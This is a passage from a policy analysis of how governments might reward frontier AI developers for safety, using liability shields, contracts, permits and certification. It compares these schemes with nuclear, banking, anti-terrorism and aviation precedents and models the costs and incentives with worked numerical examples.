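Safety groups mainly criticized preemption. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum and keep states from addressing new harms. The Senate negotiators nevertheless included an override of state AI laws in their September draft, according to Stan. Since those talks stalled, support has moved away from preemption. The latest federal bills leave stronger state laws in place, so developers could face new federal duties without getting preemption in return.

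### Government contracts

Government can also favor compliant developers when it buys AI. Ball suggests in the June Hyperdimensional essay that agencies could buy models only from certified companies. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) proposes an "AI Safety Charter" whose members would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearances and access to government data for safety research. Taxpayers would pay more if fewer bidders led to higher prices.

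Both ideas remain proposals. In 2024, California's legislature passed a related bill that would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had written a purchasing standard for them. Governor Newsom vetoed it because it would have delayed technology projects and made them more expensive.

Contracts give government considerable influence over even the largest developers, but officials may use that influence for purposes other than safety, as in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic. A law that linked contracts to safety certificates would need to bar agencies from adding conditions that weaken a developer's safeguards.

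### Land, power and permits

Data centers need sites, electricity and permits, and the federal government briefly offered help with all of these in return for safety commitments. In January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the Defense and Energy Departments to find federal land that companies could lease for frontier AI data centers. The companies would have to pay the full cost of building and running the data centers, meet security standards, and cooperate with federal evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there.

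President Trump revoked the order that July in Executive Order 14318. The new order still offered federal land and faster environmental reviews, and added the possibility of loans, grants and tax incentives. A project could qualify by its size, for example with at least $500 million in committed spending. The new order dropped the earlier order's safety conditions and did not require model testing.

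A lease suits this sort of bargain better than a permit because the government can write continuing duties into a lease and end it if the company breaks them. A construction permit gives the government less leverage once the company has finished building. However, the January conditions applied only to the federal sites, so Tarn could have avoided them by training its most dangerous models elsewhere.

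### Export permissions

A developer that meets security standards could receive a standing right to sell abroad. The Commerce Department took this approach to AI chips in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025. Cloud companies that met security and other conditions could apply for a status that let them send advanced chips to data centers in many countries without a separate license for each shipment. The department announced in May that it would rescind the rule, before most of its requirements had taken effect.

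The closest recent example is the June 2026 settlement with Anthropic, which regained its foreign customers after making safety commitments. But the department had cut off those customers less than three weeks earlier. Developers would have more reason to invest in safety beforehand if a published rule specified which measures would secure their access to foreign markets. The public would bear the risk that a rule written in advance had missed a new danger.

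### Antitrust waivers

Government could offer developers an antitrust waiver that lets them discuss safety without legal risk. Without one, competitors that agree to slow their work, or even share detailed plans, may break antitrust law. Dario Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver in 2026, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The suit makes an antitrust waiver more valuable to the companies. But with a waiver, customers could face higher prices or worse products if safety talks became a cover for limiting competition. In November, most of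 the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Narrower arrangements are possible. A 2015 law already lets companies share information about cyberattacks without antitrust concerns, and the Great American AI Act draft would have extended it to 2035. Ball suggests that a certifying body could collect safety information from several developers and pass on to each what it needs, so competitors would not have to deal with one another directly.

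### Easier proof of compliance in Europe

The European Union rewards developers that sign a code of practice, without exempting them from the law. Its AI Act imposes duties on everyone who provides a general-purpose model in the EU, and the code, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Companies that sign can point to the code as evidence of compliance, while those that don't must show compliance by other means and can expect more questions from regulators. The European Commission can also take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, which may reach 3 percent of worldwide revenue.

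OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing gives a company a simpler way to prove that it complies with the law. This benefit is modest but easy to provide, since it saves work for both the company and the regulator without reducing anyone's right to compensation. It has value only where the law imposes duties on developers.

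Other governments could offer incentives for the same compliance work. Under SB 3444, a developer with a suitable safety protocol could have qualified for immunity in Illinois by agreeing to follow the European code or letting a federal agency test its models.

### The case for "catalytic regulation"

Arbel, a law professor at the University of Alabama, makes the most general case for rewards in an April 2026 essay, which calls them "catalytic regulation." One of the essay's two main arguments is political. There was little support in Congress for mandates at the time, but a tax credit imposes no duty on anyone and does not require a senator to vote for restricting American companies.

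The other argument for rewards is that they help prepare for mandates. Regulators do not yet know which safety measures work, and many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Paying for research would improve the tests. Practices that developers adopt voluntarily could also become the standard of reasonable care in negligence cases and later be written into law. Arbel compares this with the three-point seat belt, which Volvo made standard in 1959, nine years before federal law required seat belts in new cars.

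Besides the charter for contractors, Arbel proposes:

- a tax credit for research on AI safety
- a credit, perhaps 10 percent, for customers who use AI services with a safety certificate
- patents on safety techniques, with a duty to license them to competitors at modest rates
- a presidential medal for about three organizations a year, and a public ranking of safety achievements

The research credit is meant to change priorities at companies that already have plenty of money. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised its safety team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured at the time, but gave the team only 1 or 2 percent. The credit is modeled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which helped produce hundreds of drugs for rare diseases. But that law also gave each drug seven years of market exclusivity, so its success does not show what a tax credit could do alone. An AI credit would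 also raise the problem of distinguishing safety research from ordinary product development. Arbel would use audits to enforce the distinction, and argues that companies have little reason to cheat over such small sums.

The evidence for prestige as an incentive is weaker than it looks. Workplaces in a federal program that recognizes good safety practices have injury rates about 50 percent below their industry averages, but workplaces that are already safe are the most likely to apply. A study of the Baldrige quality award estimated its benefits at 820 times its cost, but the federal agency that runs the award commissioned the study.

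The political argument soon weakened, because the MONITOR Act and the June restrictions on Anthropic mean that mandates are no longer unthinkable, although Congress has passed none. The argument about preparation is still stronger, since a licensing agency would need the tests and trained auditors that these incentives might produce. Arbel adds that the measures "foreclose nothing". That is fair for a medal or a research credit, but preemption stops states from acting, and an industry that has received immunity will probably fight to keep it.

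### Three ways to attach a benefit

The same benefit can have very different effects depending on how the law connects it to a developer's duties.

| Structure | May Tarn operate if it does not comply? | What does Tarn lose by not complying? | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory license with benefits | No | Its right to operate, and the benefit | A licensing law that also shielded license holders from some lawsuits |
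| Voluntary certificate with benefits | Yes | Only the benefit | Ball's 2025 scheme; SB 813 as first introduced |
| Benefits without conditions | Yes | Nothing | The July 2025 order on data centers |

If the license is mandatory, the benefit can be small, because Tarn has to comply anyway. The Great American AI Act draft was partly similar. It combined compulsory audits with relief from state law, but it did not license developers.

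A voluntary certificate must offer developers benefits that exceed the cost of earning it, and those with the most to hide may still not apply. If the benefit is reduced liability, the public is safer only if certification adds more care than the reduced liability removes. Unconditional benefits may help an industry grow, but government can then no longer offer them in exchange for safety work.

Market pressure can make a voluntary certificate almost as necessary as a license. In Hyperdimensional, Ball predicts that large corporations would avoid developers without a certificate and that such developers would struggle to find insurance. If that happened, Tarn would effectively have to join a scheme that the law called voluntary. A private body that denied Tarn a certificate could then harm it nearly as much as an agency that denied it a license, but Tarn might have no official decision to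 challenge in court.

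## What happened when earlier licenses came with benefits?

American law has paired permission or certification with a public benefit in nuclear power, banking, anti-terrorism products and aircraft. The nuclear and banking programs have lasted for decades, though Congress had to fix the banking program after a wave of bank failures. The anti-terrorism program has many applicants but has rarely been tested in court. In aviation, letting a manufacturer's staff certify its own aircraft contributed to two fatal crashes.

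### Nuclear power and the Price–Anderson Act

In the 1950s an American utility could get a federal license for a reactor but could not buy enough insurance to make building one worth the risk. Congress responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what the nuclear industry could owe the public after an accident and arranged for money to be available up to the cap. The original cap was $560 million, with $60 million supplied by private insurers and $500 million promised by the federal government, according to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors.

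In return, operators must carry insurance and, after a severe release of radiation, give up most of their legal defenses. Since 1975, the owners of all large reactors have also had to share the costs of any accident that exceed the operator's own coverage. By November 1982 their combined commitments exceeded $560 million, which ended the federal guarantee for large reactors.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current sums. Each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and the owners of 95 reactors can each owe up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a surcharge:

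$500 million + (95 × $165.9 million) ≈ $16.3 billion.

Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims of a very large accident could wait more than six years for the full amount. Congress would decide whether to pay for any damage above the limit.

No accident has yet cost more than the operator's own insurance covered. The most expensive, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, cost insurers about $71 million in claims and legal costs. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families. The Congressional Research Service puts the damage to the public from the Fukushima disaster in Japan at more than $90 billion, while the American liability limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion.

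#### The dispute over the subsidy

The economist Anthony Heyes, writing for the Cato Institute (2002), argues that the cap is plainly a subsidy, because operators save on insurance every year whether or not an accident happens. The size of the subsidy is less certain. A 1990 study estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year, in 2001 dollars. Heyes and a co-author corrected an error in that study and got about a tenth as much. Heyes later called both estimates unreliable, because they assume that insurers know the true odds of a disaster.

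The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* (2008) used government studies of accident risk instead. It estimated a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor per year, which is less than 1 percent of the cost of electricity from a new plant. The office warned against treating the figure as precise, and its published inputs do not reproduce it. Those inputs, a $500 billion accident that happens three times in 100 million years, give an average cost of $15,000 a year.

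It is also unclear whether the cap makes operators careless. Heyes found almost no hard evidence but expects a company to spend less on preventing a catastrophe if it will pay for only part of the damage. Operators have another reason to be careful, because an accident can destroy their own plant. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $973 million, almost 14 times what insurers paid in claims and legal costs. Heyes argues that even such losses are far below the $100 billion of damage possible in the worst case, so the NRC has to stop operators from skimping on safety.

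Insurers also help oversee nuclear plant safety. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes how American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the liability policies, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those it rates as riskier. Its ratings correlate with the NRC's reports. After Three Mile Island, the industry also created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and spreads good practice. According to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024), when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the company's board and the NRC, which led to the removal of the utility's top executives. Each plant owner has a financial reason to support such pressure, because all owners may have to pay for one operator's accident. But the NRC was regulating the same plants throughout,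 so it is hard to tell how much the insurers improved safety.

#### Copying the arrangement for AI

Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI, wants frontier developers to have strict but capped liability for catastrophes and to be required to insure against it. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness.

A pool of AI developers would be much smaller than the nuclear one. If Tarn and nine competitors each contributed $165.9 million, they would raise about $1.7 billion. To match the reactor owners' combined contribution, each would have to put in almost $1.6 billion, which the largest developers could afford but a new competitor might not. Insurers would also need to agree on what they were covering. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) expects disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) considers nuclear power the most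 direct parallel but accepts that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes can seem unclear.

The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on the developer's own losses. A reactor accident ruins the operator's plant, but Tarn's computers would keep running if a criminal used its model to attack a hospital. A liability cap would therefore remove a larger share of Tarn's reasons to be careful than of a utility's.

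### Bank charters and deposit insurance

A charter is a bank's license to operate. Chartered banks can get federal insurance, which covers each customer's deposits up to $250,000, and can borrow from the Federal Reserve when they are short of cash. Other companies generally lack these benefits. In exchange, banks must accept regular examinations and hold a minimum amount of capital, which is the owners' own money. According to Tax Notes, regulators can fine a bank, order it to stop a practice or remove its officers.

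Deposit insurance stopped the panics of the 1930s from recurring, because insured customers have no reason to rush to withdraw their money. It also created moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else bears the loss.

Suppose a bank holds $95 million in insured deposits and $5 million of its owners' money. It can make an investment that is equally likely to gain $20 million or lose $24 million. The investment loses $2 million on average, but the owners gain $7.5 million on average because they can lose only their $5 million. If the investment fails, the insurer covers the other $19 million. A rule that made the owners put in $24 million would remove the incentive to take the gamble, because they would bear the whole loss.

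Customers with deposits above the insured limit should have a reason to avoid reckless banks, but the government often protected them too. The Minneapolis Fed's *A Case for Reforming Federal Deposit Insurance* reports that in the 184 bank failures of 1987, all but 14 percent of uninsured deposits were repaid in full. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which runs the insurance, says in its own history that the failures of the late 1980s and early 1990s left the system "battered but sound".

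Congress tightened the bargain in 1991. The FDIC's *Privatizing Deposit Insurance* lists the main changes:

- Regulators must restrict a bank's activities as its capital falls, and close it promptly if its capital becomes critically low.
- Riskier banks pay higher insurance premiums.
- The FDIC must deal with a failed bank in the way that costs the insurance fund least, unless senior officials agree that the failure threatens the whole financial system.

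Premiums affect how banks behave. Banks whose premiums rose more steeply for taking risks were more likely to become safer than similar banks whose premiums rose less, though some also exploited gaps in the rules.

In March 2023 officials used the exception for threats to the financial system to protect all depositors at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, including those with balances far above the insured limit. They had a reasonable case, since the FDIC (2023) describes bank runs as a costly way to discipline banks. But each rescue gives large depositors less reason to care how their banks behave.

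An AI regulator would have trouble copying the 1991 rules, which base penalties on a bank's capital. Capital usually falls before a bank fails, although reported capital may not reflect all losses. Nobody has an equivalent measure of how close an AI developer is to a catastrophe. A licensing law could still copy the gradual penalties by tying them to events that officials can verify. For example, Tarn might lose its protection from lawsuits after one failed security audit, and its permission to train larger models after a second.

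### Anti-terrorism products and the SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is the closest precedent for offering AI developers a liability shield. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, companies feared that victims would sue them if their scanners or security services failed to stop a terrorist. The act lets the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) review such products and limit their sellers' liability, but only for claims that arise from an act of terrorism.

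Liability protection also depends on the evidence that a product works. According to DHS's *SAFETY Act*, a promising product that still needs testing can get a liability cap for up to three years. A product that DHS "designates" gets a cap that lasts longer, and one proven effective can be "certified", which gives the seller an additional legal defense. DHS sets the cap at the amount of liability insurance it requires the seller to carry, so victims can still recover up to that amount from the seller, unlike victims of misuse under Ball's proposed immunity for AI developers.

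Companies were slow to apply for Safety Act protections at first. In 2005 technology vendors complained of a burdensome process and overly restrictive criteria, according to Route Fifty's *Caught in the act* (2005). FCW's *DHS approved 65 technologies under Safety Act* (2009) reports that DHS had made 240 awards by the end of 2008, including 65 that year. The total passed 1,000 after about 15 years of approvals, according to HSToday. DHS approved another 75 in 2025, and the act's protections covered most of the stadiums for the 2026 World Cup, according to a DHS review carried in UAS Vision's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate*.

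These figures show that sellers value the protection, but not that it makes their products work better. There seems to be no official evaluation of whether the act has reduced harm. SecurityInfoWatch's *Tech Trends* reports that few court cases have involved the protection, though approval has lowered some companies' insurance premiums. One security contractor spent two years getting certified and said that certification set it apart from competitors. The act's record therefore supports the claim that companies will submit evidence in exchange for protection, but provides little evidence about the effect on public safety.

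AI models would be harder to review than a scanner, which has only one job. DHS approvals can also last for years. An explosives detector listed in DHS's *Approved Technologies* was approved in December 2024 and is protected until May 2030, and frontier developers release several generations of models in that time. An AI model might also help an attacker directly, whereas a scanner that fails leaves people exposed to somebody else's attack.

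### Aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of the checking of a new airliner to the manufacturer's own employees under a program that Congress required, as Good Morning America explains. This can speed up approval and lets the agency handle more work than its own staff could. The privilege is unusual because the company does part of the regulator's job.

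Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. A faulty sensor triggered the software before each of the aircraft's two fatal crashes. The Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) blamed the crashes on repeated and serious failures by both Boeing and the FAA.

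The employees who did the FAA's work had inherent conflicts of interest, according to the committee's preliminary findings. Boeing paid them and was under pressure to produce the aircraft quickly. Business Jet Traveler reported that in some instances in 2016, one of these employees raised a concern inside Boeing but did not pass it to the FAA. The concerns did not lead to adequate design changes.

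Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as critical to safety. The committee found that this helped the company avoid closer FAA scrutiny and additional pilot training, as Good Morning America reported.

The FAA's head, Stephen Dickson, told Congress that the certification system was not broken but could improve. The committee replied that the MAX had complied with the rules and still crashed twice. In 2021, the Transportation Department's inspector general finished a second report on the MAX's certification, and the committee's leaders said its findings matched their own (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Statements on DOT Inspector General’s Second Report*, 2021). Congress had already passed a bipartisan law to reform certification.

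Delegation worked this badly even though aviation had long accident records and detailed standards. An AI regulator would have neither, so it would be even more tempted to rely on developers' staff. The private auditors in the 2026 bills would be more independent than Boeing's employees, but in most versions the developer would still choose and pay them. The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would avoid divided loyalties if they reported directly to their agency.

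### Features behind the better and worse results

| Scheme | Who inspects | Who bears the loss after a failure | How the benefit can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | NRC, insurers and an industry body | Operator's insurer, then all reactor owners, up to the cap | The reactor stops operating |
| Banks | Government examiners | Bank's owners, then an insurance fund that banks pay for | Regulators restrict or close the bank |
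| SAFETY Act | DHS reviews evidence from the seller | Seller up to the cap, then victims | Approval expires |
| Aircraft delegation | Partly the manufacturer's employees | Manufacturer, with no special cap | FAA takes the work back |

These schemes differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of any one feature, and nuclear disasters are so rare that a good record may partly reflect luck. Still, comparing reactors with the 737 MAX suggests that independent inspection matters more than how much a company would have to pay after an accident, at least when managers face immediate pressure to launch a product. Boeing had no special cap on its liability and the crashes cost it billions of dollars, but the prospect of such losses had not made it careful enough. Reactor operators do have a cap, but people outside the company inspect their plants.

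Inspectors need enough time and knowledge to find what a company has missed or hidden. The nuclear insurers hired their own engineers, while the FAA relied on Boeing's. Adequate staff would be expensive for an AI regulator. Delegating the work to developers would save money, but inspections would lose much of the independence that makes them useful.

Companies have a reason to watch one another when one company's failure can cost the others money. Reactor owners must help pay for another operator's accident, and an expensive bank failure can raise other banks' deposit insurance premiums. Ball's plan to remove the liability shield from every client of a disgraced certifier would give those clients a similar reason. The immunity for auditors in the Great American AI Act draft would have weakened the incentive to watch others.

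The **power to withdraw a benefit** only works if officials are willing to use it. The 1991 banking rules help by requiring modest restrictions before closure becomes necessary, but the 2023 rescues show how hard it is to let an important company's customers suffer. Price–Anderson is more rigid because a reactor keeps its coverage for as long as it operates, and Congress has extended the authority to cover new reactors until the end of 2065. The duties attached to that coverage can change much sooner. In July 2026 the NRC (2026) proposed more flexible rules for almost every stage of a reactor's life. If Congress gave AI developers a liability cap, it could avoid this mismatch by making the cap expire whenever a regulator substantially weakened the accompanying safety rules.

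## When would a developer accept the bargain, and would the public gain?

A developer will join a voluntary scheme if the certificate is worth more than it costs to earn. A short calculation with illustrative dollar amounts and probabilities shows which terms matter most.

### The developer's calculation

Tarn gains by joining if

p × L × s + V > K + r × d.

On the left, p is the yearly chance of a lawsuit that Tarn would lose, L is the damages it would pay, and s is the share of those damages that the liability shield covers. V is the value of any other benefits, such as federal contracts or customers' trust. On the right, K is the cost of meeting the standard and paying for the audit, r is the revenue Tarn loses for each day that certification delays a release, and d is the number of days.

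Suppose that p is 2 percent, L is $5 billion, and the shield covers 80 percent of the damages because it applies only to misuse. The shield is then worth

2% × $5 billion × 80% = $80 million.

If compliance costs $50 million and certification delays a release by 30 days at $5 million a day, joining costs

$50 million + (30 × $5 million) = $200 million.

Tarn declines unless the other benefits are worth more than $120 million.

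Delay makes up three quarters of the cost. Without other benefits, Tarn would join only if the delay were shorter than six days, less than half the time OpenAI's GPT-5.6 spent in limited preview in 2026. A scheme that certifies the company once a year, as Ball proposed, could avoid most of the delay, but one that tests every model before release would need to offer much more.

The shield is worth less to a small company. A start-up with $1 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, whatever a court awards, so the same shield would be worth only $16 million to it. But the formula may understate the shield's appeal to companies that would pay extra to avoid a small chance of ruin. It also leaves out the cost of defending lawsuits that the developer wins.

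Ball expects reputation to be a large part of V. Developers want to sell AI to big corporations, many of them in regulated industries, and Ball thinks a certificate may influence developers more than a standard government fine would. But if reputation is worth that much, Tarn might join without any shield, and a government that offered one would have given up injured people's right to sue for nothing. California's SB 813, which now offers certification without a shield, should show how much developers value the certificate alone.

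### The public's calculation

If Tarn's models have a 0.1 percent chance each year of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The bargain could reduce or increase that loss.

| Effect on Tarn | Yearly chance of disaster | Average yearly loss | Change for the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bargain | 0.1% | $1 billion | None |
| Certification halves the chance | 0.05% | $500 million | Gain of $500 million |
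| The shield makes Tarn less careful | 0.12% | $1.2 billion | Loss of $200 million |

If certification works, Tarn's refusal to join hurts the public. The government could add slightly more than $120 million in benefits to persuade Tarn, and the public would still be well ahead. But if the shield makes Tarn less careful, the same spending would increase the danger.

If these are the only two possible outcomes, the bargain has a positive expected value when certification has more than a 29 percent chance of working. If the $200 million that Tarn spends or loses by joining is also a cost to society, the chance has to be above 57 percent. The true threshold is probably in between, because competitors would pick up some of Tarn's lost revenue. There is no good evidence on how likely a real scheme is to succeed.

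These averages do not show who bears the losses. Even if the shield did not change Tarn's behavior, it would move $80 million a year in expected losses from Tarn to the people its models harm.

### How a shield could reduce care

Like deposit insurance, the shield creates moral hazard. The size of the effect depends on how much Tarn would have paid without the shield.

Suppose Tarn is worth $100 billion. If it caused a $1 trillion disaster, it would go bankrupt after paying for only a tenth of the damage. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. A safety measure that halved the 0.1 percent annual chance of disaster would save the public an average of $500 million a year but save Tarn only $50 million. If the measure cost $200 million a year, Tarn would have no financial reason to adopt it, even with full liability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives the general result that companies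 check their AI systems too little whenever they bear only part of the cost of failure.

The shield therefore weakens an incentive that was already too small. For catastrophes, the best argument for the bargain is that a certifier could require the $200 million measure, which Tarn would never have adopted because of lawsuits alone. But Tarn would have adopted a $30 million measure to avoid liability, and with a shield that covered the whole disaster, it would do so only if the certifier required it. The public loses most from the shield when developers know of cheap precautions that certifiers overlook.

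Ball doubts that lawsuits over misuse make developers much more careful, because people sue whoever has the most money. Ball's example is Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up and built on models from Anthropic and Alibaba. If a company used Manus to harm someone, the victim would probably sue Anthropic, however small its part in the harm. If suits are that arbitrary, removing them would reduce safety only slightly. However, a careful developer has a better defense against a negligence claim than a careless one, so even arbitrary suits give developers some reason to take precautions.

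Reputation may not replace liability as a reason to invest in safety. Trout argues that market pressure is strongest when a product harms its buyers and weakest when a catastrophe harms other people. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model to other businesses and is not liable for accidents. The provider and its customers spend on safety to cut their own costs and raise their profits. A full shield would put Tarn in much the same position, with little financial reason to prevent harm that costs neither it nor its customers anything.

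A liability shield can still leave the developer with something to lose. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes that a company running AI agents post a bond. The company's liability would be capped at the amount of the bond while the agents verifiably stayed within agreed limits, but unlimited if they went outside them. This is more precise than a yearly certificate because protection depends on what the system was doing when the harm occurred. It requires reliable records of that behavior, which would be hard to get for an open-weight model running on someone else's computers.

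A liability cap can even increase what a company pays, as Trout points out in the earlier paper on nuclear power. If Tarn is worth $100 billion, a $200 billion cap with compulsory insurance would provide twice as much compensation as unlimited liability without insurance. That much insurance would be hard to find, since the whole American nuclear pool is less than a tenth as large.

### Which developers would join

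A developer that is already careful loses fewer lawsuits, so the shield is worth less to it, but it can also earn a certificate more cheaply. Suppose Tarn is careful and its competitor Brill is careless. Tarn's chance of losing a $5 billion suit is now 1 percent and Brill's is 4 percent. The shield covers 80 percent as before, and certification causes no delay.

| Developer | Value of the shield | Cost of a strict certificate | Cost of a lenient certificate |
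|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn (careful) | $40 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Brill (careless) | $160 million | $250 million | $10 million |

If the certificate is strict, Tarn joins and Brill stays out, so the scheme rewards a company for precautions it was mostly taking already. If the certificate is lenient, both join, and the larger subsidy goes to Brill, the more dangerous company, which gains $150 million to Tarn's $30 million.

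The government could attract Brill to the strict scheme with more than $90 million in other benefits. It would probably have to offer the same benefits to Tarn, which doesn't need them. A compulsory scheme avoids this problem, since Brill cannot stay out.

A voluntary scheme would also look more effective than it is, because safer developers would be more likely to join. Certified developers would then have fewer accidents than uncertified ones even if certification changed nothing. Connecticut may soon face this problem. Its 2026 law created a pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations to assess AI systems against state standards. A company that passes gets "evidentiary support" in civil cases, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026).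 To learn whether the pilot improves safety, the state would need to measure how companies behaved before they joined as well as afterward.

### Certifiers that compete by being lenient

In most of these schemes, the developer chooses and pays its certifier. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that this is the main flaw in the idea, because a strict certifier may lose customers. Kalkar and colleagues compare the arrangement to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. A bank that could not get the top rating for its mortgage securities from one agency went to another, and investors relied on ratings that did not reflect the risk.

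Ball's main safeguard is to remove the shield from every client of a certifier that loses its license. This would deter Tarn from choosing a lenient certifier only if Tarn thought revocation was likely enough. Suppose a lenient certifier would save Tarn $40 million a year in compliance costs, and the shield is again worth $80 million. Tarn would do better with the lenient certifier unless the yearly chance of revocation was above 50 percent. Few regulators revoke licenses that often, so the penalty would need to last several years or be combined with other penalties.

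Ball also suggests rules to keep certifiers independent, such as making their staff sell shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who come from the industry. Developers could leave if certification turned out worse for them than ordinary liability, which Ball presents as a market test of the two systems. But developers would be choosing the system that suits them, and the people they might harm would have no say.

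#### The case for regulatory markets

Ball took much of this scheme from Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Their paper *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) proposes that government set the outcomes AI companies must achieve and license private regulators to enforce them. Each company would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another that does the job more cheaply. Because companies could not opt out, this version needs no shield to attract them and covers careless ones too.

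*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that existing AI rules lack technical detail. A law may require a developer to make its system "fair" or "robust" without specifying how to measure either. By contrast, a doll fails Canada's toy rules if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second and the flame then travels 127 millimeters in seven seconds or less. Private regulators would have a commercial reason to invent equally precise tests for AI.

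Hadfield and Clark object to leaving this work to the bodies that now write industry standards. Company engineers do most of the drafting, and the public has to pay to read the results. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen AI standards. This arrangement matters little for standards on screw threads, or on boiler safety, where everyone agrees on the goal. But AI standards involve political choices about which harms to accept, and Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make those choices.

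To prevent leniency, a private regulator under the proposal would have to meet the government's targets to keep its license, however much its customers like it. According to Fathom's *The Cognitive Revolution Podcast*, Hadfield and Andrew Freedman of Fathom, the group behind SB 813, hope for a "race to the top" in safety standards and discuss how to prevent a race to the bottom.

This answer works best for harms that happen often enough to count, such as fraud, and badly for catastrophes. If a private regulator oversaw ten developers, each with a 0.1 percent yearly chance of disaster, a disaster would occur about once a century. Even a careless regulator could therefore meet a target of no disasters for decades. Government would have to judge the regulator on something easier to observe, such as how many planted faults it finds, and would again need good tests.

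#### Changing who pays or who bears the loss

Kalkar and colleagues would let developers pay for certification but not choose the certifier. Companies would pay fees into a common fund, and an independent administrator would assign and pay the evaluators, who could not sell advice to the companies they assess. These rules would remove most of evaluators' reason to please a particular developer. They would also remove the competition for customers that Ball, and Hadfield and Clark, rely on to lower costs and improve methods, although evaluators could still compete for assignments. Kalkar and colleagues also note that evaluators are few and often share professional circles with developers' staff, a problem the fund would not solve. The proposal would guarantee income for evaluators, and all four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation.

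AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that overlooks a danger loses its own money, while a lenient certifier loses only future business. But Trout shows that the risk of losing money does not always make insurers strict. Some have underpriced their policies to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. For frontier AI, Trout recommends a single specialist insurer that would cover only catastrophes and ideally be owned by the developers it insures. Having only one insurer would prevent undercutting, but developers that owned their insurer might all underestimate the same dangers.

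### Rewards and punishments in a race

Competition gives developers another reason to be careless, because a developer that takes precautions may lose to one that does not. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies that have earned others the most.

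Two developers race to be first with a new AI technology. In each round, a developer either takes precautions, which cost time and money, or skips them and moves faster. The first to finish wins a large prize. If the winner skipped precautions, a disaster may destroy everything it has gained.

Let x be the speed of a reckless developer relative to a safe one, and q the chance that recklessness ends in disaster. Two reckless developers get the prize x times sooner but keep it with a probability of only 1 − q. They would therefore do better if both were safe whenever

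(1 − q) × x < 1, which means q > 1 − 1/x.

This is not enough to make them safe, because a reckless developer beats a safe one to the prize. Suppose each type faces one safe competitor and one reckless competitor. The safe developer wins half a prize on average across the two races, while the reckless one wins one and a half, or three times as much. Safe behavior therefore spreads only if

q > 1 − 1/(3x).

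If recklessness makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33 percent and 78 percent. Between those thresholds, developers would be better off if they all acted safely, but they learn to be reckless.

Han and colleagues then let safe developers slow down a reckless competitor as punishment, for instance by reporting it or refusing to share research, or help a safe one go faster as a reward. Either response also slows the developer that makes it. Between the two thresholds, punishment usually reduced recklessness more, and could work even when it slowed the punisher as much as the target. Rewards did better only when the giver lost a lot of speed and the recipient gained much more.

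Below the lower threshold, effective punishment did harm because it held back risk-taking that benefited the developers overall. Rewards did not have this effect. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and that punishment may be better once the danger is clearly high. *Trust or Check?* (2026) presents a newer model that adds users who decide how often to check an AI system's work. It also finds that stronger punishment favors safe development and that weak enforcement lets unsafe developers persist.

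This appears to support incentives over licensing while the danger is uncertain. But the reward in the model makes a safe developer faster, as a quick permit for a data center might. A liability shield reduces what a developer loses in a disaster, and in the basic model the prospect of that loss is the only deterrent to recklessness. If a shield let reckless developers keep half their winnings after a disaster, then with x at 1.5 safe behavior would not spread, however likely a disaster was. Ball's shield excludes reckless developers, which would help if courts could reliably identify them.

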